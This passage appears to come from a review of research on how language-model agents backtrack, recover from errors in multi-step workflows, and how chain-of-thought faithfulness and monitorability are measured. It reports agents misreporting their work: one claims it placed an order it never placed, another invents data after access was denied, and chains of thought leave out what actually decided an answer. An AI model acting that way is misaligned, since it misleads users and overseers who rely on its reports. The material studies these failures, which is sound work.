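
This makes it extremely hard to leave a wrong branch. With five parallel connections per link, a model heading back towards the fork crosses a link with probability 5/6 and then continues backwards with probability 1/6, so it gets past the link about 14% of the time. Any other move turns it round, and its training then takes it back to the far end. It escapes a branch with three links about once in 370 tries, and a branch with 15 links about once in seven trillion.

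In Wei and Kim's version of reinforcement learning, the policy receives a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for every move. Long detours into wrong branches therefore score badly, and the policy learns to keep backtracking once it has turned around. With 15 branches of 15 links each, the trained policy needed about 900 moves on average.

Unlike real training, the toy setting lets every attempt continue until it reaches the target, so the reward always contains some information. A language model's attempts have a length limit, so all the attempts in a GRPO group can fail. A penalty on every move can also do harm in a clinic, where Murphy and Saenz's agent asked too few questions because each one carried a penalty.

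Wei and Kim also show that fine-tuning works if the examples come from the policy that has learned to backtrack. Like Pyligent's result, this shows that supervised training can teach backtracking if the examples contain it. Reinforcement learning has the advantage of training the policy on the wrong turns it tends to make itself.

That advantage helps little if the policy never backtracks. In 2025, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to two small models of about the same size, one Qwen and one Llama, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen improved far more. Before this training, it already checked its results and backtracked, which Llama rarely did. After fine-tuning on examples of these habits, Llama improved much as Qwen had, even when the solutions in the examples were wrong. Beresnev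 and colleagues take this as evidence that the structure of a search can matter more than whether its final answer is correct.

Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, measured what reinforcement learning adds to fine-tuning when a model reaches a dead end. They fine-tuned two models, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-8B, on 30,000 maze solutions computed by a program, then trained them with reinforcement learning on another 12,000 mazes. Next they placed the models at about 2,500 dead ends where the only way to reach the goal was to reverse the last move, and recorded the probability each model gave to reversing it.

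Reinforcement learning raised the average probability of backing out, the only useful move, from 6.5% to 16.9% for SmolLM3-3B and from 0.7% to 15.4% for Qwen3-8B. Both models still usually failed to back out. After training, Qwen3-8B gave backing out zero probability at 1,824 of the dead ends, nearly three-quarters, so its average at the others must have been about 57%. It had apparently learned to recognize some kinds of dead end quite well and others not at all. More attempts at the dead ends where the probability was zero would not help, because the model would never sample the move that training needs to reinforce.

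The comparison also favours reinforcement learning, since a program that knows the shortest route supplies few examples of turning back. The maths experiments are a fairer test because the comparison models had learned by distillation, which means fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning. Saha and colleagues took a partial solution to a competition problem, inserted a step from a different problem, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. Adding reinforcement learning after distillation raised the share of cases in which the inserted step did not spoil the answer from 7.7% to 13.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 9.0% to 13.2% for Gemma 3 12B.

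Part of such a gain can come from solving more problems in general. Gemma's accuracy without the inserted step also rose, from 23.6% to 26.4%. The share of that accuracy it kept when the step was inserted rose from 38% to 50%, so its ability to recover does seem to have improved. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, gained 29 points, but its two versions came from separate training routes, so other differences could explain much of that. The inserted step is also about an unrelated problem, which makes it easier to ignore than a plausible mistake of the model's own.

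Reinforcement learning also had a drawback. Without help, Qwen3-8B solved 7.6% of 500 mazes after fine-tuning and 13.0% after reinforcement learning. But when software blocked every illegal move, the fine-tuned version solved 62.6% and the version with reinforcement learning only 39.2%. Saha and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the policy better at following the rules but less likely to try different routes. Its maths solutions also became less varied. Variety matters for recovery because going back to the right step doesn't help if the model then chooses the same route again.

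### Saying "wait" and changing course

A model that writes "wait, let me check that" in its chain of thought may not be reconsidering its answer. In *First Try Matters* (2025), Kang, Deng and colleagues examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first arriving at an answer to a maths problem. Most of these reflections confirmed the first answer, and few changed it. Fine-tuning on examples with more reflection mainly improved the first answers and did little to help the models correct wrong ones.

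When a model's first answer is right, a careful check should confirm it. The important measure is how often the model corrects its wrong answers, which can't be determined from its final accuracy or the number of times it writes "wait". Suppose two models each start with 80 right answers out of 100. The first confirms all 100 answers, while the second corrects ten of its 20 wrong answers and changes ten right ones to wrong ones. Both finish with 80 right answers, and both may have written "wait" a hundred times.

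Conversely, a model can switch answers without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same layers many times before it produces a word. Because its training used varying numbers of passes, they could read off the answer it would have given after each pass.

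The model reversed its answer on 32% of 260 multiple-choice questions, meaning that one answer led for at least three passes in a row and a different one later took over and became the final answer. Asked what starfish are, for example, it first favoured "fish" and then settled on "echinoderm". In 72% of reversals, the answer it dropped was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The model switched to the correct answer in 52% of reversals.

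Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal than in cases without one. Cui and Ye conclude that the model does better because it revises, but the comparison doesn't establish that, since the questions that prompt reversals may differ from the rest. The model also has an unusual design. Still, the experiment shows that revision doesn't require words, so the lack of a "wait" in a chain of thought is weak evidence that the model didn't revise.

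### When backtracking makes things worse

More backtracking doesn't always help. In 2025, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues compared models that search within one long chain of thought with models that make many separate attempts. Backtracking helped on Sudoku and hurt on Countdown. A long search uses computation that could have gone to several fresh attempts, and it may keep returning to the same bad idea. Another study from that year, *How Much Backtracking Is Enough?*, also found that the value of backtracking depends on the task and on the training examples.

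*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 500 puzzles in the Spatial-Gym environment. The model draws a line across a grid, one move at a time, from a start point to an end point. The line must obey rules, such as passing through certain dots or separating stones of different colours. In one version, the model could undo its moves. None of the models had special training for the puzzles.

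| Model | Solved without backtracking | Solved with backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11.4% | 9.6% |
| Nemotron 49B | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| R1 Distill 32B | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Magistral Small | 2.6% | 5.3% |

The four weaker models improved, while three of the four stronger ones got worse. Several of these changes could be due to chance, since one percentage point is only five puzzles. But GPT-OSS solved 29 fewer puzzles. Humans solved 98% of the set.

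Kaesberg and colleagues found that the models used backtracking to shorten their lines, not to explore other ways of satisfying the rules. A program that always takes the shortest path ignores the rules and still solves 6.4% of the puzzles. Moving towards that behaviour would help a model that scores below 6.4% and hurt one that scores above it. This fits the pattern fairly well. Kaesberg and colleagues also suggest that training for confident answers discourages the stronger models from backtracking, but they did not test this.

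Every model reached the end point more often when it could undo moves. GPT-OSS reached it in 94% of puzzles, up from 85%, but it solved fewer puzzles, so the share in which its finished line broke a rule rose from 69% to about 84%. Backtracking got it out of positions with no legal moves, where the problem was obvious. A model gets no such sign when its line reaches the end point but breaks a rule, or when it writes a fluent memo that recommends the failed limitation defence.

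## Recovering from failed actions in a workflow

A wrong action in a workflow may have changed a file, sent an email or placed an order, and the agent cannot undo any of that just by changing its reasoning. This makes recovery harder than in a puzzle, where an agent that backs out of a dead end loses only the moves it wasted.

In the limitation defence, the finance director's letter admitting the debt dates from May 2021. Suppose the agent misreads the date and enters the letter in its case chronology under May 2019. The file saves normally. Six years from May 2019 end in May 2025, a month before the supplier issued its claim, so the agent's memo now concludes that the claim is too late. The agent drafts a defence on that basis and emails the client this conclusion. This is a latent error, a mistake that produces no error message and shows only in later steps. Here it shows when the agent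 indexes the correspondence and lists the same letter under 2021.

To recover, the agent has to do five things:

- notice that the two dates conflict
- locate the source of the conflict, by opening the letter to see which date is right
- repair the chronology
- repair what followed from it, including the memo, the draft defence and the advice the client has already read
- avoid repeating the mistake, for example by rechecking other dates it took from the same poor scan.

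An agent that corrects the chronology and stops there leaves the client with the wrong advice.

### What repairs are worth over fifty steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps, the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and any unrepaired error spoils the result. If errors are independent and the agent repairs none of them, it succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If it fully repairs 80% of them, only 0.4% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the probability rises to 0.996⁵⁰, or about 82%. Without repairs, it would have to get 99.6% of steps right to do as well.

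Errors in a workflow are not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. The models were more likely to make mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models did not reduce this effect, but letting the model reason before it answered did.

The objection doesn't change the 36%, because without repairs the first error already spoils the task. It does change the 82%. Suppose the first error lowers the agent's accuracy to 94% for all later steps, even if the agent repairs it, because the record of the error stays in the context. Each later step then leaves no damage with probability 1 − 0.06 × 0.2, or 0.988. If *k* is the step with the first error, the chance of success is

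P = 0.98⁵⁰ + Σₖ (0.98ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.988⁵⁰⁻ᵏ)

which is about 73%. If the agent also repairs only half of its later errors, the chance falls to about 60%.

Later work suggests that the effect is weaker in the best models but hasn't disappeared. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), failed attempts in the context biased new attempts towards similar errors. The bias was strongest in smaller open models and weaker in frontier models, and labelling the failed attempt as wrong generally didn't remove it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples in which even GPT-5.2 carried errors from its earlier replies into later ones, although examples don't show how often this happens. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that performance dropped by 10% to 42% after one earlier mistake in the conversation and by 24% to 62% after five. On difficult science questions, more than three-quarters of the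 wrong answers from seven open models repeated a mistake from the conversation.

One remedy is to hide the failed attempt from the model. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested this on small programming models. Those with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved more problems by starting over than by repairing their own failed programs, but at 7 billion parameters the difference disappeared. Adding a similar amount of code from other, solved problems did no harm, so the failed program seems to cause the damage, not the longer context.

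That works for a programming exercise, which the model can start again, but an agent that restarts a workflow still faces the changes it has already made. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiments on this effect planted errors in histories with no environment behind them, so they can't separate the effect of an error's record from the effect of its consequences. The paper warns against removing only the record. If software removes the misread date from the agent's context but leaves it in the chronology, the agent will later read it from a file that it has no reason to doubt.

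### Errors that stay hidden

Hu, Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of recovery from latent errors in *CUA-Recovery* (October 2026), which studied agents that operate desktop applications through the screen and, in some cases, the command line. They joined existing computer tasks into longer workflows in which the agent had to find a value in one application and use it in another. Because they had computed the correct value at every step, they could trace a failure to its root cause, the earliest uncorrected action that made the agent fail.

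Six agents produced 619 failures for the test. Planning and perception errors, such as choosing records from the wrong year or ordering the wrong amount after misreading a quantity, caused 57% of them. Misclicks and other execution errors caused only 19%. Half of the errors took at least 17 steps to become evident, and 60% of those that became evident at all did so only at the final step. In one case, the agent Kimi-K3 failed to open a user's order history at step 3, carried on, and falsely reported at step 43 that it had placed his usual lunch order.

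The researchers then replayed each failure up to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause and let the same agent continue. The agent saw the earlier steps as its own history and got no warning. Experts had removed any unrelated earlier mistakes, so there was only one error to find.

The agents rarely noticed the error. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate, 44% five steps after the error, and no other agent reached 33% at any point. Full recovery was even less common. GPT 5.5 had the best result, 25.5% on Pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of ordinary tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of its own errors.

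These rates may understate how well the agents recover in general, because the test gives each agent only tasks it had already failed. Each agent also faces different errors, so the rates don't rank the agents fairly. But in practice an agent has to recover from its own failures, and nobody warns it about them.

Recognizing the problem helped surprisingly little. Averaged over the six agents, attempts in which the agent did so succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the rest. Many agents identified the problem but left the damaged data as it was, or repaired one part and missed its consequences. In the limitation case, an agent might similarly remark on the conflicting dates and send the memo anyway. The gap may be small partly because the researchers counted only explicit recognition, and an agent can correct a value without comment.

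Hu and colleagues suggest that errors become easier to notice but harder to trace as time passes. This is plausible, but the evidence below is thin. The agents could see only their last 20 screenshots, so the screenshot of the original mistake dropped out of view between 20 and 25 steps after it. Over that interval, GPT 5.5's rate of noticing errors rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, while its task success rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern, but its drop in success rate from 7.7% to zero could reflect a single task, since 7.7% is one in 13. Fewer failures also lasted long enough to test at 25 steps, so the results at 20 and 25 steps don't cover the same cases.

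To train recovery, the researchers took failures from a separate set of workflows and had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, continue from each one with a hint about the error. If the model failed, they made the hint more specific, and if it still failed, a teacher model took over. They kept a continuation only if a program confirmed that it completed the task. They then removed the hints and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 8,577 recoveries. This is close to Pyligent's training on failed branches, except that the model here has to find the error itself and repair its effects in the applications.

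| Training of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Inherited errors noticed | Ordinary tasks solved from a clean start (Pass@3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Successful attempts only | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 24.5% |

The recoveries and the successful attempts formed training sets of the same size, drawn from the same workflows, which suggests that the model learned something from the recoveries that it would not have learned from more practice. The researchers built the training workflows from the ordinary tasks, but the model also improved from 24.1% to 34.9% on a separate set of tasks on live websites.

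Full recovery remained very rare. Training raised Pass@3 from 1.2% to 4.7% when the model took over immediately after one of the original model's errors. When it started 20 or more steps after the error, Pass@3 was zero both before and after training. The trained model was much better at noticing errors and completing tasks, but it still could not recover from a mistake whose effects had spread.

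### Practising on failed tool calls

Recorded recoveries go out of date as the model improves and starts to make different mistakes. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, but ordinary GRPO learns nothing when every attempt in a group fails.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, turn each failed tool call into a new training example. Training starts with normal GRPO. The software then adds an error message after every attempt whose call was malformed or didn't fully match the reference call. Malformed calls get a standard message. For the others, a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter error simulator writes a message like those real software returns. The policy receives the original conversation, its failed call and the message, and generates a new group of attempts for GRPO. The software uses the most recent errors first, so the policy trains on mistakes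 it still makes.

If the message helps some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO has a training signal even though all the original attempts failed.

Zhang and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of tasks with at least one failed call that still succeed. On a test of tool use over several turns, their method raised this rate for Qwen3-8B by an average of 5.7 points over ordinary GRPO. Overall accuracy was 46.75% with their method, 42.75% with ordinary GRPO, and 44.88% with Dr. GRPO, a variant with no special treatment of errors. The untrained model scored 28.75%, so ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the total improvement.

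The extra attempts use more computation, but that doesn't seem to explain the gain. With the same number of training updates, GRPO scored 41.75% and the new method scored 46.75%. The content of the messages mattered more. When every error produced the same generic message, accuracy was 44.00%, so less than a third of the four-point gain remained without specific diagnoses.

The simulator can write a specific diagnosis because it is given the correct call. Zhang and colleagues instruct it not to give the answer away, and two annotators judged that 96% of a sample of its messages complied. Yet the paper's example of a suitable message, "parameter status expects value OPEN", names the correct value. Real software sometimes does this too, so the practice has some use, but a word processor will never report that the year in the chronology should be 2021. The simulator also reports mistakes that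 real software would accept without an error message, so the training gives much better practice at repairing mistakes than at noticing them.

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) addresses noticing errors more directly. Li and Cai first measured how often an untrained Qwen3-8B recovered without help. A judge model found errors in 19.5% of Qwen3-8B's steps and judged that Qwen3-8B later corrected 18.7% of those errors. Qwen3-8B corrected every error in 14.2% of the attempts that contained any, and in only 3.4% of such attempts on a test with simulated customers.

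ReflectPO finds places to practise by comparing the policy's own attempts. If several attempts at a task begin identically, then diverge and end with different rewards, the software takes the worst one and a better one. A stronger model compares the steps after the split and writes a hint about what to reconsider. The software restores the environment to its state after the questionable steps, so their effects are still there, and the policy continues with the hint. It also creates hints where an attempt has gone round in a loop. The advantage of the new steps is

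A = (reward of the recovery − reward of the original attempt) / σ

limited to between −1 and +1, where σ measures how much the advantages at branching points vary across the batch. A recovery therefore earns credit only if it ends better than the attempt it came from.

The software deletes the hint before updating the policy, so the policy learns to correct the mistake when nobody has pointed it out. Fission-GRPO instead keeps the error message in the context during training.

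In one of Li and Cai's examples, a user wants a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. The agent converts the amount to $2,857.14 but sets the limit to $20,000, and the software accepts it. The trained agent then identifies the currency error and corrects the limit, without any indication from outside that the call was wrong.

ReflectPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score over two benchmarks from 39.6 to 45.4. The model reached 41.3 with Reinforce++, which ReflectPO builds on, and 42.0 with Fission-GRPO. Fission-GRPO lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 33.2 before training to 32.0, so its benefits may depend heavily on the training data and the model. Better credit assignment alone, without any practice at recovery, accounted for nearly half of ReflectPO's lead over Reinforce++.

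Compared with Reinforce++, ReflectPO raised the share of errors that the agent corrected by only 2.5 percentage points, and the share of attempts in which it corrected all of them by 2.7. About four out of five errors still went uncorrected. An agent that repaired a fifth of its errors in the 50-step example would succeed about 45% of the time instead of 82%. Much of ReflectPO's benefit probably comes from the agent making fewer errors.

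### The same error in a different place

Some failures need no training to fix, because the agent already has the information but doesn't act on it. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models on three kinds of error. The right response in their tests was to repeat the call after a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, to correct the value if the error message identified a wrong one, and to stop and tell the user if the system denied access.

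Software normally reports a tool error in the message that returns the tool's result. When errors arrived this way, five of the first six models retried the call after a temporary fault in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and described the error in a note attached to the user's message, the same five models nearly always responded correctly to temporary and correctable faults.

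But removing the failed call had a serious side effect in Llama models. Llama 3.3 70B stopped after 95% of access denials when the error appeared in the usual place, but after only 2% when the note replaced the failed call. The note's wording was not the problem, because the model stopped every time when the failed call stayed in the history and the same note followed in a new user message. Even an instruction not to call any tool again had no effect on the smaller Llama 3.1 until the instruction appeared in a new message.

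Woo and colleagues built the version with the new message into the software that runs the models. On one benchmark, it raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. On another, with longer tasks, it made no measurable difference. The software recognizes errors by their wording, and it attached the right advice to only 30% of the visible errors on the first benchmark. It can't help when a call succeeds but does the wrong thing.

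In a small test, a data service denied a coding agent access. Without the change, Qwen3-32B reported the problem in three of its six runs and invented the data in the other three. With the change, it reported the problem in every run.

Advice to retry can itself cause harm. If the agent sends the lisinopril prescription to the pharmacy and the connection times out, the order may already have arrived, and a second attempt could create a duplicate. Woo and colleagues did not test any actions with such side effects. They recommend limiting automatic retries to calls that only read data or are known to be safe to repeat. For anything else, the software should first check whether the original action went through.

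### Going back to a saved state

Developers can save copies of a model's working environment and let it return to one, instead of teaching it to repair damage. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and files at every decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note on what it has learned. The software restores the files and context from that point and adds the note, so the agent doesn't have to find and reverse every consequence of its mistake.

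Their tests use 82 engineering assignments with hidden checklists. After each submission, the agent learns the first requirement it failed. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments when it could only continue from its current state and 87.8% with AgentRewind. In a more direct comparison, the researchers took 50 states in which the agent had repeatedly failed and let it try again from identical copies. It recovered from 30% of these states with AgentRewind and 8% without it.

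In one assignment, the agent had to repair software for astronomical images and catalogue a collection, while leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. With a wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote those files with valid images. An agent that carried on created new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the originals back but lost its repairs, and it failed in all 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and completed the assignment.

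The researchers also restored the agent's context without restoring the files. Success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate when the agent carried on without restoring anything. Restoring only the context is risky because the agent then works from a record that no longer matches the files.

A model that can rewind after a failed action may not use the option well. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let small models rewind in two puzzle games and two simulated worlds. A model trained with ordinary GRPO did slightly worse in all four when it could rewind than when it couldn't. They then trained a model to rewind and to write useful notes, rewarding each note according to how much further the agent got after rewinding than on the branch it had abandoned. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, this model solved 76.6% of the puzzles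 without rewinding and 87.5% with it.

The most impressive result from Ye and colleagues' agent, in Minesweeper, is also the least transferable to professional work. The agent solved 63.5% of the boards when a fatal mistake ended the game and 95.3% when it could have up to three attempts. Stepping on a mine shows where the mine is, and after a rewind the agent keeps that knowledge without losing the game. A doctor can't inject a drug to find out whether a patient is allergic and then undo the injection. Ye and colleagues warn that restoring a simulated state does not reverse the consequences of real actions.

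AgentRewind has the same limit, since it restores files but can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. In professional work, recovery therefore depends on who or what has already responded to the action.

| Action | Can a saved state undo it? | What repair takes |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a chronology or a draft memo | Yes, if nobody else has relied on it | Restoring the earlier version |
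| Sending a prescription to a pharmacy | No | Cancelling it and confirming that the pharmacy hasn't dispensed it |
| Emailing advice to a client | No | Sending a correction and finding out whether the client has acted on the advice |
| Filing a motion | No | Asking to withdraw or amend it, though the other side may already have read it |
| Giving a dose | No | Monitoring the patient and treating any harm |

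Restoring a saved state can make things worse if it erases the agent's record of an outside action. If an agent rewinds to a point before it sent a prescription, its restored context will suggest that the patient still needs one. The software would have to keep a separate log of outside actions and show it to the agent after every rewind.

None of these studies tested recovery in a real clinical or legal workflow. Their agents worked with simulated customers, desktop applications, code and games, where a program could usually check whether the final state was right. In a law firm, there may be no such check until the other side replies to the defence. So the agent that misread the letter has to reread it before emailing the client, when correcting the date in the chronology can still fix everything.

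## What faithful reasoning means and how it is tested

A lawyer who reviews an agent's advice before it reaches the client may read the chain of thought to look for mistakes, such as a misread date. This helps only if the chain is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They wrote before chains of thought were common, when an explanation was usually separate from the prediction. A chain of thought can also be part of the reasoning process, because the model uses the text it has already written to produce what comes next. It may therefore describe the causes of an answer, be one of them, or do both.

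Suppose an associate asks a model whether a clause capping a supplier's liability at £50,000 in its standard terms is valid under English law. She adds that a senior partner thinks it is. Such a cap has to be reasonable, and the model writes that the clause is valid because the two companies had similar bargaining power and the customer could have insured against a larger loss. If the model would have answered "invalid" without the partner's remark, its chain of thought is unfaithful, because it leaves out the remark that decided the answer.

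### Faithfulness and its neighbours

An unfaithful chain can be correct, because the clause may well be valid and every sentence in the chain may be true. If the model instead writes that it is deferring to the partner, the chain is faithful even if the partner is wrong.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it. They also argue that people cannot test faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who knew enough about how the model worked to judge an explanation would not need one. Researchers often fail to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 16 of 42 recent medical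 AI papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to make the model interpretable, as did one of four law papers.

Consistency between the reasoning and the answer is a weaker property than faithfulness. If a model argues that the cap is unreasonable but answers "valid", something outside the argument must have influenced the answer. But an argument for "valid" followed by that answer is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model can usually find arguments for either side.

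Reasoning is load-bearing if the answer depends causally on it, and decorative if the answer does not. A decorative chain is not necessarily misleading. If the clause instead excluded liability for deaths caused by the supplier's negligence, which English law forbids, a model that has learned this rule well would answer "invalid" with or without a chain. If the model wrote out the rule first, deleting that text would not change the answer, but the text would still give the lawyer the correct reason for it, provided the model's internal computation used the rule.

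Reasoning that affects the answer can also hide the answer's main cause. In the £50,000 cap example, the partner's remark might make the model more likely to write that the customer could have insured. That sentence then leads the model to answer that the cap is reasonable. Changing the sentence to "could not have insured" would change the answer too, but the lawyer would still not learn that the partner's remark had led the model to write the original sentence.

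Monitorability depends on what the reader wants to know. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) follow Guan and colleagues in defining it as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The property may be an influence on the answer (such as the partner's remark), a step in the process (such as whether the model considered insurance), or a feature of the outcome (such as an invented authority in the memo). The chain about the cap could be useful for checking whether the model considered insurance but useless for detecting deference to the partner.

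### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested faithfulness by adding features to questions to push a model towards a particular answer. In a common version of this test, researchers ask a question plainly, then ask it again with a remark such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the answer switches to A, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the 2023 experiment as a test of the idea that the question affects the answer only through the chain. The results contradicted this idea, because the added features changed the answers but the chains didn't mention them.

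The partner's remark is this kind of hint. If adding it changes many answers from "invalid" to "valid" and the chains don't mention it, the chains as a group omit a real influence. The test cannot show which answers the remark decided, because the model may sometimes answer "valid" without it. It also doesn't show that the rest of a chain is false, since the insurance point may also have influenced the answer.

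A chain of thought that mentions a cue in the prompt is not necessarily faithful, because models often restate everything in the prompt. If the model's answer doesn't change, the test reveals little. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many failed to mention the cue in those cases. It treats these omissions as hidden unfaithfulness, which seems too harsh because a cue that had no effect doesn't belong in an account of what produced the answer.

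*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain which leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. It samples many chains for the same question and measures how often at least one of them passes the test. With a professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 with 16 chains, while the two other models stayed below 0.5. With black squares or metadata as hints, more samples made little difference. The result shows that some omissions are a matter of chance, but the associate reads only one chain, which may still omit the hint.

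### Cutting or corrupting the chain

Also in 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut the chain of thought short or put a mistake in it, then checked whether the answer changed. In the contract case, an experimenter could replace the sentence on bargaining power with "the customer had no other supplier and could not negotiate", delete everything after it, and let the model continue.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) did this with 21,238 continuations from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. Jia and Mu started from questions the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, removed everything after it, and had the model continue from there. Another model sorted the results.

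| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Ignored the change | Openly corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model depended more on the altered text on questions that were harder for it. The pattern also appeared among 29 subjects with the same multiple-choice format, where the last figure ranged from 7.5% to 53.7%. Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the type of change. That may be true on average, but the type of change made a large difference on multistep arithmetic, where altering a number misled the model 64.5% of the time and altering the argument in words misled it at most 24.2% of the time.

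Two human annotators agreed in all 500 cases they checked on whether the model had followed the change to a wrong answer. Judgments of whether the model ignored the change or corrected it are much less reliable. With different instructions to the judge, the share of correct continuations that counted as ignoring the change ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

When the model follows an altered step to a wrong answer, the answer depended on that step in that continuation. This doesn't show that the original step stated every cause of the original answer, as the partner's remark illustrates. When the answer stays the same, the step may have had no effect, or the model may have corrected the mistake. A model trained well in recovery would correct it, so its reasoning could seem to hardly matter.

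A decorative chain can still describe the grounds of the answer accurately, as in the clause about negligent deaths, so Jia and Mu go too far when they also conclude that on easy tasks the chain carries no signal for a monitor. But length and apparent care are poor guides to which steps matter. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) measured the causal effect of single steps and classed about 35% of those written by the open model Kimi-K2.6 as decorative. Across the models it tested, the decorative steps included some in which the model appeared to check its own work.

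### Changing the question

Another approach edits the facts in the question. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, formalises one version. The experimenter changes a factor in the question that the chain treats as decisive, then checks whether the new answer fits the original reasoning. If the chain relies on similar bargaining power to find the cap reasonable, the associate could make the supplier a monopolist. An answer that stays "valid" suggests that something else was decisive, though the model may have found a new argument for the new facts. An answer that changes to "invalid" shows that bargaining power matters, but the partner's remark may also matter.

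Bürger and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They remove a fact from the question, measure how much less often the model gives the target answer, and compare this with how often the chains use the fact as a reason. The share of target answers that must have depended on the fact is at least

R = (rate with the fact − rate without it) / rate with the fact

and the monitorability score is

M = share of those answers whose chains use the fact as a reason / R

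up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the model answers "valid" in 60% of attempts with the partner's remark and 45% without it. R is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. If only 5% of the chains behind the "valid" answers treat the remark as a reason, M is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2.

A score below 1 shows that the chains as a group mention the influence too rarely. A score of 1 is weaker evidence, because R is only a lower bound. The remark may also have influenced some answers that would have been "valid" anyway. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by describing every fact as influential. The method also takes a thousand or more chains to estimate each rate, so a law firm could use it to assess a model but could hardly use it to check a single memo.

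### Measuring what passes through the chain

Hints and edited facts only test for influences that somebody has thought of in advance. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, published in May, look for a measure that works on any task. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer, and require that information relevant to the answer flows from P through C to A, with no shortcut from P to A. This gives three conditions:

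- Sufficiency: the chain settles the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer, so the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

To test sufficiency, a separate model reads the chain and predicts the answer, and the entropy of its prediction measures the uncertainty. To test completeness, software blocks the answer's direct access to the prompt and measures how far the answer's probabilities shift, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. If the probability of "valid" falls from 90% to 60%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Blocking access to the chain instead gives a similar measure of necessity.

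A second method calculates how sensitive the model's answer is to a tiny change in each token. With gₜ for the sensitivity to token *t*, the two scores are

direct effect of the prompt = (sum of gₜ over the prompt) / (sum of gₜ over all tokens)

dependence on the chain = (sum of gₜ over the chain) / (sum of gₜ over all tokens)

A faithful chain should have a low score on the first and a high score on the second.

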